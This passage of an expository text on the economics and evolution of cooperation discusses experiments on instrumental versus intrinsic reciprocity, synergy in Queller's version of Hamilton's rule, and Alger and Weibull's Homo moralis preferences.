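One person's intrinsic reciprocity can also be another's reason for instrumental reciprocity, since a selfish person has good reason to be kind to someone who repays kindness for its own sake. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, studied this with a trust game, in which one player entrusts money to another who may return some of it. All pairs played twice. In one treatment they knew this from the start, and in the other the second game came as a surprise, so nobody could have returned money in the first game for the sake of the second. According to *You always meet twice*, another version of the study, subjects anticipated instrumental reciprocity and rewarded intrinsic reciprocity.

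### Accepting losses in a game that may end

Cabral and colleagues ran an experiment in which chances to do favours came at irregular times. In each period a computer drew a payoff between −100 and 100 for each of two players, with the two payoffs adding up to at least zero. If both players approved, they received those payoffs, and if either vetoed, both got nothing. A player who approved a loss therefore did the partner a favour, and might hope for one in return when a later draw gave the partner the loss.

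The subjects were 132 undergraduates at New York University, each of whom played ten of these repeated games. Each game lasted at least six periods, over which the stakes shrank by a fifth from one period to the next. From then on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each period. Some subjects kept the same partner for all ten games and others got a new one for each game. In each group, some subjects learned when a game had reached its last period and others did not.

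A selfish player who wants to keep the exchange going accepts losses up to a limit that doesn't depend on how much the partner gains. An altruist accepts a bigger loss when the partner gains more. The choices of 98 subjects depended only on their own payoff, and those of another 26 also depended on the partner's payoff. Cabral and colleagues also scored how kind each partner had been so far. This score had a statistically significant effect in only five of 121 individual regressions, about as many as would be expected by chance.

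When partners changed between games, subjects who knew they were in the last period accepted 11.2% of the losses they were offered, compared with 19.4% in earlier periods. Subjects who kept the same partner, and whose relationship therefore continued after the last period of one game, showed no such drop.

The drop is good evidence of instrumental reciprocity, but subjects still accepted at more than half the earlier rate. Expected repayment cannot explain these last acceptances, and past kindness had no visible effect on most subjects, so they most likely came from the minority who took the partner's payoff into account. Cabral and colleagues conclude that the sacrifices came mainly from selfish, forward-looking behaviour. That seems right for most of their subjects, but some help continued even when subjects knew the interaction was ending.

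Past kindness may have had an indirect effect. Among subjects who kept their partner and did not learn when a game was ending, those whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. The published version, by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), likewise mentions a subtler effect of past kindness on behaviour. This could be gratitude, or it could be self-interest, since a partner who has accepted large losses before will probably do so again and is worth keeping.

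According to *Favor Trading* (Jacobson and Petrie, 2013), Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens found that much of the cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma was strategic, and Anna Dreber and colleagues concluded that strategy and social preferences both matter.

### Friends at Harvard

Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, studied Harvard undergraduates who could interact after the experiment, unlike laboratory strangers, who meet again only if the experimenter arranges it. They asked students in two dormitories to list their ten best friends and paid a small reward when a friend listed them back. Some months later, 181 students divided 50 tokens between themselves and each of several named students, from direct friends to people several links away in the network. They also divided tokens with an unnamed student from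 their dormitory. A token was worth three times as much to the recipient as to the giver, the same, or a third as much, depending on the version.

The students made each choice under two conditions. In the anonymous treatment, neither the giver nor the recipient learned which choice the experimenters had carried out, so a friend could not know whom to thank. In the non-anonymous treatment, both found out.

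When tokens tripled in value, students in the anonymous treatment gave a direct friend about nine tokens more than they gave a distant student, or 52% of the average gift of 17.4 tokens to a nameless partner. When givers were identified, gifts to friends rose by about four tokens more than gifts to distant students did, or another 24% of the same average. Concern for friends thus had about twice the effect of the prospect of future interaction.

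When tokens were worth only a third as much to the recipient as to the giver, students still favoured their friends, but identifying the giver no longer raised gifts to friends more than gifts to others. Repeated-game theory explains why. If I give up 30 cents so that a friend gets 10, he would have to return at least 30 for me to break even, which would leave him worse off than if I had kept the money. If students had wanted to look generous to their friends, identifying the giver should have raised these wasteful gifts too, perhaps even more.

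In a second experiment, Leider and colleagues asked students the most they would pay, out of their own $45, for a partner to receive $30, using a random price like the one Levy and Lo used for relatives. Dividing the average maximum by 30 gives an average weight on the partner's payoff.

| Partner | Anonymous | Average weight | Non-anonymous | Apparent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct friend | $12.77 | 0.43 | $14.54 | 0.48 |
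| Most distant student | $7.09 | 0.24 | $8.11 | 0.27 |

At these averages, a student would lend to a friend in the helping game, even in secret, but not to a distant student. Someone who saw only the non-anonymous choices would make the analyst's mistake on a small scale, putting the weight on friends at 0.48 and counting some expected repayment as affection.

Friends may repay a gift out of gratitude or for fear of losing the friendship, and models of both motives predict larger gifts only when giving creates value. Leider and colleagues distinguished the two motives by looking at mutual friends. A person who fails to repay may lose the mutual friends too, so a selfish partner has more reason to repay when there are many of them, whereas gratitude should not depend on their number. In the second experiment, gifts were larger between students connected by more separate paths through the network,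 even after allowing for how closely they were linked. Among direct friends in the first experiment, gifts of tripled tokens also rose with the number of these paths, but not with the time the friends spent together. These results favour self-interested repayment, although close-knit friends may also differ in how grateful they are.

Being identified also raised gifts to distant students, even when giving was wasteful. People may dislike looking mean. Malmendier, te Velde and Weber (2014), in *Rethinking Reciprocity*, treat such social pressure as a motive external to the giver's own preferences. Evidence from their laboratory game indicates that researchers who ignore external motives substantially overestimate fairness and altruism, even when one person is responding to another's earlier choice. Some of what looks like intrinsic reciprocity may therefore be a wish to avoid an awkward refusal,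 and would disappear if the person could leave unnoticed.

### Gifts in Paraguayan villages

Undergraduates rarely depend on one another for food or medical bills. Ligon and Schechter (2011), in *Motives for Sharing in Social Networks*, used a similar design in 15 villages in rural Paraguay, where informal loans and gifts matter a great deal. Each of 371 villagers received 14,000 guaraníes (about $3, slightly less than a day's farm wages) and could send any part of it to another household. The researchers doubled whatever a villager sent.

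Each villager made four decisions. The recipient was either a household drawn at random or one that the villager picked, and the villager's name either stayed secret or became known to the recipient. To keep the names secret, the researchers added a random sum to every gift and delivered all of a household's anonymous money in one envelope.

| Average gift, in thousands of guaraníes | Random household | Chosen household |
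|---|---|---|
| Giver's name secret | 5.08 | 5.39 |
| Giver's name revealed | 5.47 | 5.93 |

Gifts averaged 0.31 more than the baseline of 5.08 when givers chose the recipient but stayed anonymous, which Ligon and Schechter attribute to concern for that household. They averaged 0.39 more than the baseline when a random household learned the giver's name, which Ligon and Schechter attribute to the village's rewards and punishments for generosity in general. Adding both amounts to the baseline gives 5.78. The average gift to a chosen household that knew the giver was 0.15 higher than this. Ligon and Schechter use that difference to measure reciprocity, but it is too small to distinguish from zero. Reciprocity and the village's rewards and punishments, the two motives that require a known giver, together made up 9% of that average gift.

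Repayment mattered much more to one group of villagers than it did on average. When asked how they had decided, 86 villagers said it was important that the recipient would know who had sent the money. Their measured reciprocity was 0.77, about five times the average.

Villagers who gave more gifts to other households in ordinary life showed more reciprocity in the experiment, but no more baseline generosity or concern for the household they chose. Better-connected villagers also showed more reciprocity. These correlations are modest, and Ligon and Schechter tested many at once. Still, the correlations suggest that a weight estimated from secret gifts, which accounted for nearly all the giving in the experiment, may do little to predict who gives to whom in the village.

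Here, as in Ligon and Schechter, "reciprocity" covers both repaying an old debt and currying favour for the future. A villager who sends money to the man who paid for her medicine last year wants him to know she sent it, whichever motive she has. We could tell which it was if we knew whether she would still send the money if he were about to leave the village for good, but the experiment did not include such a recipient.

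## Partners who produce more together than apart

Two people who will never meet again may still have a reason to help each other if their help is worth more when both give it. Suppose the two neighbours in the helping game each need the other's tool for a repair, and each repair also needs a van to fetch timber. If both lend, both repairs happen and the neighbours share a van, which saves each of them 4. If only one lends, only one repair happens, so there is nobody to share a van with.

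| | Second neighbour helps | Second neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First neighbour helps** | 11, 11 | −3, 10 |
| **First neighbour refuses** | 10, −3 | 0, 0 |

The saving is a synergy, because neither loan produces it alone. Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, writes it as d, for "deviation from additivity". When mutual refusal is worth 0, d equals a player's payoff when both help, minus both his payoff when only he helps and his payoff when only the other does. Here that gives 11 − (−3) − 10 = 4. In the original helping game it gives 7 − (−3) − 10 = 0. Queller points out that b, c and d are enough to describe any game in which two players in the same position each choose between two actions.

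The bonus from working together can also be negative. Among penduline tits, one or both parents desert the nest after the eggs are laid. Van Cleve and Akçay (*Pathways to social evolution*, 2012) cite evidence that a single parent has more than a 50% chance of raising the clutch, so the second parent adds less than the first.

### Gains that are not synergy

Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for mutual benefit. In the original helping game, both neighbours gain 7 when they help each other, although the synergy term d is 0. If lending lowers the lender's payoff by 3, raises the other's by 1 and gives each a bonus of 1 when both lend, d is positive, but each still loses 1 when both lend.

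Jaffe tends to treat any interaction in which both sides win as synergistic. For example, he says that a rich person who gives a blanket to a poor one produces a synergistic increase in utility. But the blanket is just worth more to the recipient than to the donor, as b is larger than c in the helping game. In another example, two wasp mothers each spend half their time guarding a shared brood, so it is never alone. If the danger is proportional to the time the brood is unguarded, each mother removes half of it, and their effects add without synergy. There is synergy if a single lapse is fatal. Suppose ten raids come at random moments and any one of them would destroy an unguarded brood. A lone mother who guards half the time saves her brood about once in a thousand times, while two who take turns always save theirs.

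An economy of scale is a fall in the cost per unit as volume grows. A baker can achieve one alone by filling the oven, but scale can also be a source of synergy when several people contribute to the same good. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) multiplies each additional cooperator's contribution by a factor ω relative to the previous one, so contributions grow if ω is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. If the first cooperator adds 10 and ω is 1.2, the second adds 12 and the third 14.4, for a total of 36.4 instead of 30.

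Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014), in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, distinguish such "synergies of scale" from "synergies of kind", where the value of help depends on whether the recipient also helps. Collective hunting often involves both. Only the hunters get the meat, which is a positive synergy of kind, but extra hunters may add less and less, which is a negative synergy of scale. In a two-player game, the single number d combines both effects, so they can be distinguished only in groups of at least three.

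Jaffe concedes that "no unambiguous definition exists for synergy", but proposes dividing the joint result by the sum of the separate results and counting any ratio above 1 as synergy. For the neighbours with the van, the ratio is 22/14, or about 1.57. For whole societies, he instead uses energy consumption per head, which falls with the size of ant and termite colonies and of cities in Denmark, the United States and Brazil. This is closer to a measure of scale than of synergy. Low consumption could also reflect poverty rather than efficiency, since people in a large city may use less electricity simply because their homes are smaller.

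Reciprocity needs a later occasion for returning the favour. Without the van, selfish neighbours lend only if they are likely enough to meet again, but with it they can both lend even at their last meeting, because the saving arrives the same weekend. Queller also separates reciprocity from synergy. In a lichen, an alga supplies carbon and a fungus supplies nitrogen, and each can gain if its contribution leads the other to give more back, even if the effects simply add up. Jaffe argues that synergy must drive the cooperation between ants and butterflies because the two cannot exchange genes. Their inability to exchange genes rules out kinship, but reciprocity could still explain the cooperation.

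### Why a selfish partner helps

A selfish neighbour who expects the other to lend now gets 11 by lending and 10 by refusing, so he lends. In general, mutual help is an equilibrium between selfish players when b − c + d is at least b, that is, when d is at least c. The benefit b does not affect this condition because a player receives it whether or not he helps.

Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, since a neighbour who lends alone loses 3. Game theorists call a game with these two equilibria a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. If a selfish neighbour thinks the other will lend with probability p, lending changes his expected payoff by 4p − 3, so he lends if p is at least 75%, or c/d in general. With a bonus of 10 instead of 4, he would need only 30%.

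Synergy is a property of the payoffs, and a self-interested person who understands the situation already takes it into account. Adding a concern for synergistic partners to his utility function would treat a change in his circumstances as a change in his motives. In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, chance determines whether a group has synergy or diminishing returns, with the same odds for cooperators and defectors. People in such a model can move from one kind of group to the other without their preferences changing.

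An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing b. If the borrowed tool becomes worth 20 to the borrower and nothing else changes, including the lender's expectations, an altruist has more reason to lend but a selfish neighbour does not. The experimenter could also announce that the partner has already refused. A selfish neighbour would then refuse too, but an altruist with a weight above 0.3 would still lend.

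Synergy can make a small amount of altruism matter more. In the original game, putting a weight of 0.1 on the other's payoff doesn't lead a person to lend, because 10 × 0.1 is less than 3. With the van, lending changes his utility by −3 + 1 + 4.4p, where p is the probability he assigns to the other lending. He therefore lends if p is at least about 45%, compared with 75% if he put no weight on the other's payoff. His utility function needs no extra weight for people who can share a van.

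### The case for its importance

Jaffe says synergy is probably the most important driver in the evolution of cooperation. He defines it broadly as the process by which emergent properties arise through social interactions. His example is insects that together carry home food too large for any one of them. In human economies, he traces much of it to the division of labour, which Adam Smith credited with the greatest improvement in productivity.

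*Agent based simulations visualize Adam Smith's invisible hand* (Jaffé, 2015) tests this idea in a simulated economy where agents collect and trade two goods. Division of labour raised output when the environment was heterogeneous, but gave no benefit when it was homogeneous. The gains also depended on the agents doing complementary work and being able to synchronise their activities. The simulation is evidence that synergy can make a society richer. But these conditions concern the environment and technology, so it gives no reason to think that the agents must care about their trading partners.

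Peter Corning independently developed a similar view, which he called the Synergism Hypothesis. According to Jaffe, it holds that various kinds of cooperative effects have played a key role in evolution because selection favours the combinations that produce them. Corning's work with Eörs Szathmáry gives synergy the leading role without using relatedness, and focuses on synergies of scale and selection between groups.

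Jaffe applies the idea far beyond social behaviour, to major transitions in evolution such as the joining of replicating molecules into genomes, the origin of cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and multicellular life. He argues that in each case, partners that harvested nature in different ways did better together. This is a good argument that synergy matters for fitness, but it does little to justify a new term in utility functions, because synergy could bring replicating molecules together even though they have no preferences.

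### The simulations behind the ranking

Jaffe ranks synergy above assortment and assortment above kinship, and supports the ranking with a simulation from Montoreano and Jaffe's *Relative importance of social synergy, assortation and networks* (2013). They placed 10,000 agents on a network, where each agent either gave up c points to help its neighbours or did not help. Each agent that was helped received 10 points. After each round, low-scoring agents copied the characteristics of higher-scoring neighbours. They varied c from 1 to 10 and the initial share of cooperators from 1% to 100%, and ran every combination 20 times for up to 500 rounds.

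To represent assortment, they gave some agents a tolerance and a tag, a random number between 0 and 1. A cooperator with a tag helped only neighbours whose tags were close enough to its own. The networks were either regular grids or random graphs, and in some versions agents also dealt with their neighbours' neighbours.

For four of the twelve set-ups, the table shows the highest cost at which cooperators ended up in the majority. A zero means they did not end up in the majority at any cost tested.

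| Set-up | Starting with 25% cooperators | Starting with 50% cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, one partner per round, no tags | 0 | 0 |
| Grid, four neighbours, no tags | 2 | 2 |
| Random network, no tags | 1 | 2 |
| Random network, with tags | 9 | 9 |

Tags had a large effect, and the type of network had little. Montoreano and Jaffe still ranked synergy first, arguing that some ratio of benefit to cost always allowed cooperation to establish itself. But in their own results, cooperation did not establish itself at any cost from 1 to 10 on the grid with one partner per round and no tags.

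The larger problem is that the simulation contains no synergy in the sense of d. An agent gains 10 when it is helped and loses c when it helps, and its payoff is the sum of the two. Montoreano and Jaffe use "synergy" to mean the ratio of b to c. They found that cooperators never won a majority when c was above 10, which shows that the benefit of help has to exceed the helper's loss. The same is true in the original helping game, which has no synergy.

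The simulation does not support ranking kinship last either. Montoreano and Jaffe use tags to stand for every form of assortment, including kinship, so they cannot compare kinship with the other forms. The network was the factor that ranked last in their study. The agents also inherit a rule for helping and have no preferences, so even a sound ranking would describe which rules spread without showing what people want.

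### A version of Hamilton's rule with a bonus

Queller's extension of Hamilton's rule offers a better way to study relatedness and synergy together, because it gives each its own term. Helping spreads when

rb + sd > c

(Queller's full version has a further term for benefits that come back through a partner's response.) The synergism coefficient s measures how closely the genes for helping go together with meetings in which both partners help. In a very large population where helpers always help, van Veelen gives it as

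s = r + (1 − r)p

where p is the share of helpers in the population. This is the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper. With probability r the partner shares the trait because of relatedness, and otherwise the partner is a random member of the population, who helps with probability p.

Queller calls selection through d "kind selection" because helpers bring the bonus only to others of their own kind. For example, if two ant queens start a colony together and one dies before the first workers hatch, the survivor inherits her brood, an advantage a lone queen never has.

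With b = 10, c = 3 and d = 4, the rule gives the following results.

| Partners | r | Net advantage of helping | Helping spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | −3 + 4p | More than 75% already help |
| First cousins | 1/8 | −1.25 + 3.5p | More than 36% already help |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 0.5 + 3p | Always |

Among strangers, synergy can keep helping common but cannot get it started. For helping to get started among half-siblings, as in the earlier example, it takes both relatedness and the bonus. Asking which of the two matters more therefore has no general answer. Van Cleve and Akçay find a similar interaction between relatedness and reciprocity. In a long repeated game without a bonus, where each player copies the partner's last action with probability ρ, helping spreads if

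b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ)

For first cousins who never copy each other, b must be more than 8 times c, and for strangers with ρ = 0.2 it must be more than 5 times c. For first cousins with ρ = 0.2, b must be only about 3.15 times c. In the helping game b is 10/3 times c, which is enough.

The 75% for strangers is also the confidence that a selfish neighbour needed before he would lend, because s equals p when r is zero, and p is then the chance that any given partner will help. For a person deciding whether to lend, s therefore corresponds to a belief about what the partner will do, and d is part of the payoff. Jaffe hopes to bring Queller's tools into economics, but this term does not translate into a preference.

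### When complementary work favours altruism or spite

Synergy can still affect preferences indirectly, by changing which of them natural selection favours. Alger describes a family of games in which a person who puts in effort x while the partner puts in y receives

(m + ky)x − x²

The fishing game was the case with m = 10 and k = −0.5. Multiplying out the bracket produces the term kxy, which plays the same role as d. The parameter k measures how much one person's effort raises the return to the other's effort. If people meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, selfish preferences prevail whatever the value of k. This changes when each person can see the weight α that the other puts on a partner's payoff.

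Suppose two people build a boat together, with m = 10 and k = 0.5. A selfish builder does best with an effort of 5 + y/4, where y is his partner's effort, so two selfish builders each settle on 6.67 and receive 44.44. A rare newcomer who gives his partner's payoff a weight of 1/3 chooses 5 + y/3, which is more than a selfish builder would choose against the same partner. His selfish partner sees this and works harder too, because the newcomer's effort raises the return to his own. The newcomer's effort settles at 7.27 and his partner's at 6.82.

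If the partner had stayed at 6.67, the newcomer's extra effort would have reduced his payoff by 0.37. But the partner's response adds 0.55, so the newcomer receives 44.63, more than the 44.44 that selfish builders get from each other. The partner receives even more, 46.49, but nearly all selfish builders work with one another, so this hardly helps them as a group, and altruism spreads.

Alger explains the advantage as a commitment. A selfish builder might promise an effort of 7.27 to encourage his partner, but he would prefer to work less, and the partner would know it. The altruist will keep to the higher effort because he wants to. But the advantage has a limit. A newcomer who cared about his partner as much as himself would work so hard that he received only 42.86.

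The weight that resists invasion by any other is

α* = k/(2 − k)

| | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight on the partner | 1/3 | −0.2 |
| Effort if both are selfish | 6.67 | 4 |
| Effort at the stable weight | 7.5 | 4.17 |
| Effort that is best for the pair | 10 | 3.33 |
| Payoff to each if both are selfish | 44.44 | 16 |
| Payoff to each at the stable weight | 46.88 | 15.63 |

When the partners' work is complementary, the stable weight moves effort part of the way towards the level that is best for the pair. A selfish newcomer can no longer invade, because the altruistic partner cuts effort to 7.27, which leaves the newcomer with 46.49 instead of 46.88.

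On the lake, the same mechanism favours spite. A person who visibly wants others to do badly will fish hard whatever they do, and since his catch lowers the return to their effort, they fish less. He gains from this while spiteful people are rare. Once everyone is spiteful, they all fish more than selfish people would and receive less. Alger reports that the pattern holds beyond this formula, for preferences that are a weighted sum of the two payoffs, in games where each pair has a single equilibrium. A stable weight on the other person's payoff must be positive when each person's effort raises the return to the other's, and negative when it lowers that return.

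These results depend on partners seeing each other's preferences and reacting to them. If the altruistic boat-builder's weight is hidden, his partner assumes he is selfish and works 6.67. The altruist then chooses 7.22 and receives 44.14, less than the 44.44 of the selfish majority. If a selfish builder could pass for an altruist, his partner would work 6.82, he would choose 6.70, and he would receive 44.95, more than the 44.63 a real altruist receives when his weight is visible. The argument therefore works best in small communities, where people know one another well and pretence is hard to keep up.

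People who know one another's preferences can also choose whom to work with, which the boat-builders cannot. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that neither selfish preferences nor preferences for the most efficient outcome are then sure to prevail. For instance, selfish people can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium with each other and do worse than others.

Even where the commitment effect works, it does not produce the term Jaffe proposed. The boat-builder's weight of 1/3 applies to everything his partner gains, whether or not it comes from their joint work. Unless he has a different weight for each activity, he would also lend his neighbour a tool in the original helping game, which involves no synergy and requires only a weight above 0.3.

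## Which utility function natural selection favours when like meets like

When people meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, selfish preferences prevail, because a rare altruist hardly ever meets another altruist. But people deal mostly with relatives, neighbours and colleagues, many of whom got their values from the same parents or teachers. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) kept preferences hidden and changed only who meets whom. They found that the preferences that survive combine self-interest with a concern for what would happen if the other person acted in the same way.

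### How often like meets like

The index of assortment describes who meets whom in a very large population where nearly everyone (the residents) has the same preferences and a few newcomers have different ones. It is the probability that a resident meets a resident, minus the probability that a newcomer meets a resident, as the newcomers' share of the population shrinks to zero. In that limit, residents almost always meet other residents, so the index equals the probability that a newcomer meets another newcomer. It is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when each type meets only its own.

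The index is one half between siblings, the same as their relatedness, if each child takes its preferences from one of its two parents with equal probability. A child with a rare preference almost always has just one parent who shares it, so a sibling has an even chance of having it too. The calculation is the same whether children inherit the preference genetically or learn it from their parents.

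The index can also be positive between unrelated people. In an example from Alger and Weibull, a teacher at a business school changes the ethics of 40 students in a class of 100. After graduation, half of all students set up a business with a classmate and the rest find a partner from another school. A converted student who chooses a classmate has a 39 in 99 chance of getting another convert, and one who goes elsewhere has almost no chance. The index is therefore ½ × 39/99, or about 0.20. Converts meet each other because new ideas and business partners both tend to come from the same class, even though no student looks for a partner with the same ethics or could recognise one.

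### What Homo moralis wants

Alger and Weibull call the surviving type Homo moralis. Its utility function is

u = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other did the same

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the person is selfish. At κ = 1 he always does whatever would be best for him if both did it, much as Immanuel Kant told people to act only on rules that they could want everyone to follow.

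In the helping game, a neighbour who expects the other to refuse loses 3 by lending, but would have gained 7 if the other had lent too. Lending is worth (1 − κ) × (−3) + κ × 7, or 10κ − 3, to him, so he lends if κ is above 0.3. The hypothetical payoff affects how much he values lending, but he still expects the other neighbour to refuse whatever he does.

The formula predates Alger and Weibull's work. Grafen's 1979 function for relatives has the same form, and Bergstrom's "semi-Kantian" siblings correspond to κ = ½. Alger and Weibull added a test of whether this function could withstand competition from every other continuous utility function.

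### Why newcomers cannot do better

They prove that Homo moralis is evolutionarily stable if κ equals the index of assortment. When nearly everyone has these preferences, the few newcomers who behave differently earn less than the residents.

The fishing game from the study of random meetings makes the reason visible. Suppose that the two people on the lake are now siblings, so that the index is ½. Residents put in effort x and a rare newcomer puts in effort z. Half the time the newcomer's partner is a resident, and half the time it is another newcomer who also chooses z. The newcomer's average payoff is

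½ × payoff from z against x + ½ × payoff from z against z

This equals the utility that a Homo moralis with κ = ½ would get from choosing z against a partner who chooses x. The residents already choose the fishing effort that maximises this expression, so a newcomer can't do better than they do and can match them only by choosing the same effort.

With the same payoffs as before, Homo moralis residents choose an effort of 3.64 and receive 16.53. Selfish newcomers choose 4.04 and average 16.32, because half of them share the lake with another selfish newcomer. When the roles are reversed, selfish residents choose 4 and receive 16, while rare Homo moralis newcomers choose 3.62 and average 16.20, so they spread.

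The theorem has several conditions:

- The population is very large, people interact in pairs, and nobody can choose or leave a partner.
- Preferences are private, but people have correct beliefs about how often they will meet each type, and each type's behaviour is a best reply given those beliefs.
- Payoffs and utilities change continuously with the actions, and the available actions form a bounded range without gaps. In the helping game, this means that people can lend with any probability from 0 to 1.
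- Homo moralis has only one best reply to any behaviour on which a population of its own kind could settle.

Conversely, a type can be invaded if it settles on a single behaviour that Homo moralis with the right κ would not choose, provided that newcomers committed to any given action can appear.

Selfishness is thus unstable exactly when assortment would lead Homo moralis to act differently. With an index of 0.2, both types refuse to lend in the helping game, so selection favours neither. Above 0.3, a man who lends because he fears his mother's disapproval resists invasion in that game as well as Homo moralis does. Alger and Weibull's result is therefore mainly about behaviour. Homo moralis is distinctive because its single formula gives the stable behaviour in game after game, whereas fear of a mother's disapproval might not.

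The theorem is the best support so far for Jaffe's letter a, which stands for benefits through assortment, because assortment here determines a weight in the utility function. But the weight applies to a hypothetical payoff of one's own, and the partner's payoff does not appear in the formula.

Because κ depends on who meets whom and not on the payoffs, one person can have several degrees of morality, such as ½ towards a sister and 0 towards a stranger. If the business students can recognise former classmates but not their ethics, the stable κ is 39/99 (about 0.39) between classmates and 0 between graduates of different schools. In the helping game they would lend to classmates and refuse everyone else. An observer could mistake this for a higher weight on insiders' payoffs, which the students don't have.

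### An altruist with the same weight

Without synergy, an altruist and a Homo moralis with equal weights make the same choice in the helping game, since each helps if the weight times b exceeds c. They also settle on the same effort in the fishing game. Their choices differ when the shared van adds a bonus of 4 for each neighbour if both lend. The table gives the change in utility from helping when α and κ are both 0.25.

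| | Partner expected to refuse | Partner expected to help |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| **Homo moralis** | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The first column matches the earlier case of the half-siblings who shared a bonus. If the partner is expected to refuse, the altruist weighs 2.5 against a cost of 3 and refuses, while Homo moralis weighs 3.5 against 3 and helps. If the partner is expected to help, both help, and the altruist gains more from helping than Homo moralis does because he also counts a quarter of the partner's bonus.

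Altruists can therefore get stuck refusing to help each other. When the index is 0.25, rare newcomers who always help then invade. Alger finds the same weakness in a standard stag hunt, where altruists with a weight equal to the index may not be stable, although Homo moralis is.

Giving the altruist a larger weight α does not make it behave like Homo moralis. When there is a van, Homo moralis helps a partner who refuses, and the altruist does so only if α is above 0.3. But without the van Homo moralis refuses, while an altruist with α above 0.3 would lend. No fixed α reproduces both choices, so an economist who adds concern for others to a utility function has to choose the right form for the term as well as the right size.

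If Homo moralis has κ = ¼ and thinks the partner will help with probability p, helping raises his utility by 0.5 + 3p. Under Queller's rule for synergy, this is also the net advantage of helping among half-siblings when a share p of the population helps. The relatedness in Queller's synergism coefficient corresponds to κ, which is part of Homo moralis's preferences, and the rest of the coefficient corresponds to his belief about the partner.

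People are sometimes better off meeting a selfish person than meeting homo moralis. Alger and Weibull take an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, which one can picture as two people in a boat. If one steers and the other rows, the one who steers gets 2 and the rower gets 1. If both do the same, they get nothing. In a certain country everyone insists on steering. A selfish visitor rows, since 1 is better than 0, and so does a visitor who cares about the local as much as himself. In both cases the local gets 2. A homo moralis visitor with κ = 1 tosses a coin, because that is the best rule if both people follow it, and the local gets only 1 on average.

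### Islands, migration and war

The 2013 model takes the index of assortment as given. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2020) derives it from a model of a population spread over a very large number of islands, each with the same number of adults. In every period the adults on each island play a game, and their material payoffs affect how many children they have. Each child moves to another island with probability m. The children then compete for the places of adults who have died. Since some children stay on their home island, neighbours often share an ancestor, and the descendants of a newcomer meet each other even while they are rare in the whole population.

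Staying at home has a second effect that the 2013 model leaves out. If a man's neighbour has more food, the neighbour's children take places that his own children might have had. Alger and colleagues measure this with a coefficient λ, which is the fitness he loses when his neighbour's payoff rises, divided by the fitness he gains when his own rises by the same amount. λ is positive under local competition, but negative if a neighbour's success helps him, for example by helping their island win wars.

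For an island with two adults, and a game that has only a small effect on fitness, the following utility function resists invasion:

(1 − r) × own payoff + r(1 − λ) × own payoff if the neighbour did the same − λ(1 − r) × neighbour's payoff

Here r is relatedness, the chance that a newcomer's neighbour descends from the same first newcomer. The function combines self-interest, the Kantian concern of Homo moralis, and a separate weight on the neighbour's payoff. That weight represents spite when λ is positive and altruism when λ is negative. The function reduces to Homo moralis with κ = r only when λ = 0.

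The separate weight arises because economists measure money and goods rather than fitness. If Alger and colleagues had written the function in terms of fitness, it would have contained only self-interest and the Kantian concern, because fitness already includes the effects of local competition.

In the helping game without synergy, all this comes down to one net weight on the neighbour's gain:

(r − λ)/(1 − rλ)

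A person lends if the net weight times b exceeds c, so the net weight must again be above 0.3. The table applies Alger and colleagues' formulas to islands with two adults where half of the children move away. In the last row, children learn their preferences instead of inheriting them, and half of them look for a role model on another island.

| Conditions on the islands | r | Kantian weight | Weight on neighbour's payoff | Net weight |
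|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults die after each period | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 80% of adults survive each period | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| All adults die, 25% risk of war | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| All adults die, 80% risk of war | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Children imitate successful adults | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.29 | −0.20 |

In the first row, the Kantian concern and the spite cancel out, so people who are related to their neighbours treat them as a selfish person would. Biologists call this Taylor's cancellation result. When most adults survive, relatedness is 0.31, which on its own would be just enough for people to lend, but they refuse to because local competition lowers the net weight to 0.17.

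War works against spite. In the model, some islands are paired at random to fight. Everyone on the losing island dies, and the winners' children take over both islands. If an island's odds of winning rise with its total payoff, a neighbour's gain also helps everyone else on the island win. Spite disappears when the risk of war in each generation reaches 2(1 − m)²/n, where n is the number of adults on an island. That is 25% on the islands in the table, but only 5% with ten adults. Above that risk, the weight on neighbours' payoffs is positive.

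People lend only if the risk of war is high enough, and the more children migrate, the higher that risk must be. When half of the children move away, it must exceed 64% per generation, but when only a tenth do, 16% is enough. These thresholds are the same for islands of any size. If the odds of winning a war depend mainly on an island's weakest member, selection favours particular concern for the poorest. The utility function covers only people on the same island, so it leaves open whether they would also want to hurt outsiders in peacetime.

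The last row bears on Jaffe's view that the differences between genetic and cultural transmission matter much less than the similarities. In this scenario every adult dies and leaves one child, who may look for a role model and prefers a successful one. An adult gains followers by outdoing the neighbours, so competition within the island is fiercer than under genetic transmission. With a net weight of −0.20, a person would give up as much as 2 to stop a neighbour from getting 10. The net weight stays negative at any island size as long as some children look for a role model on their home island. Alger and colleagues' imitation rule is one of many possible rules, but it shows that the same argument from selection can yield kindness under genetic transmission and spite under cultural transmission.

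### Rival preferences, visible preferences and unequal roles

The 2013 theorem covers any utility function that is continuous in the two people's actions. This excludes Rabin's reciprocators, whose utility also depends on what they believe about each other's intentions. Even so, reciprocators who all acted alike could not invade a population of Homo moralis, because in a single meeting with hidden preferences, a rare type's payoff depends on its actions, not its motives. They might, however, be just as stable as Homo moralis in games where they behave the same way.

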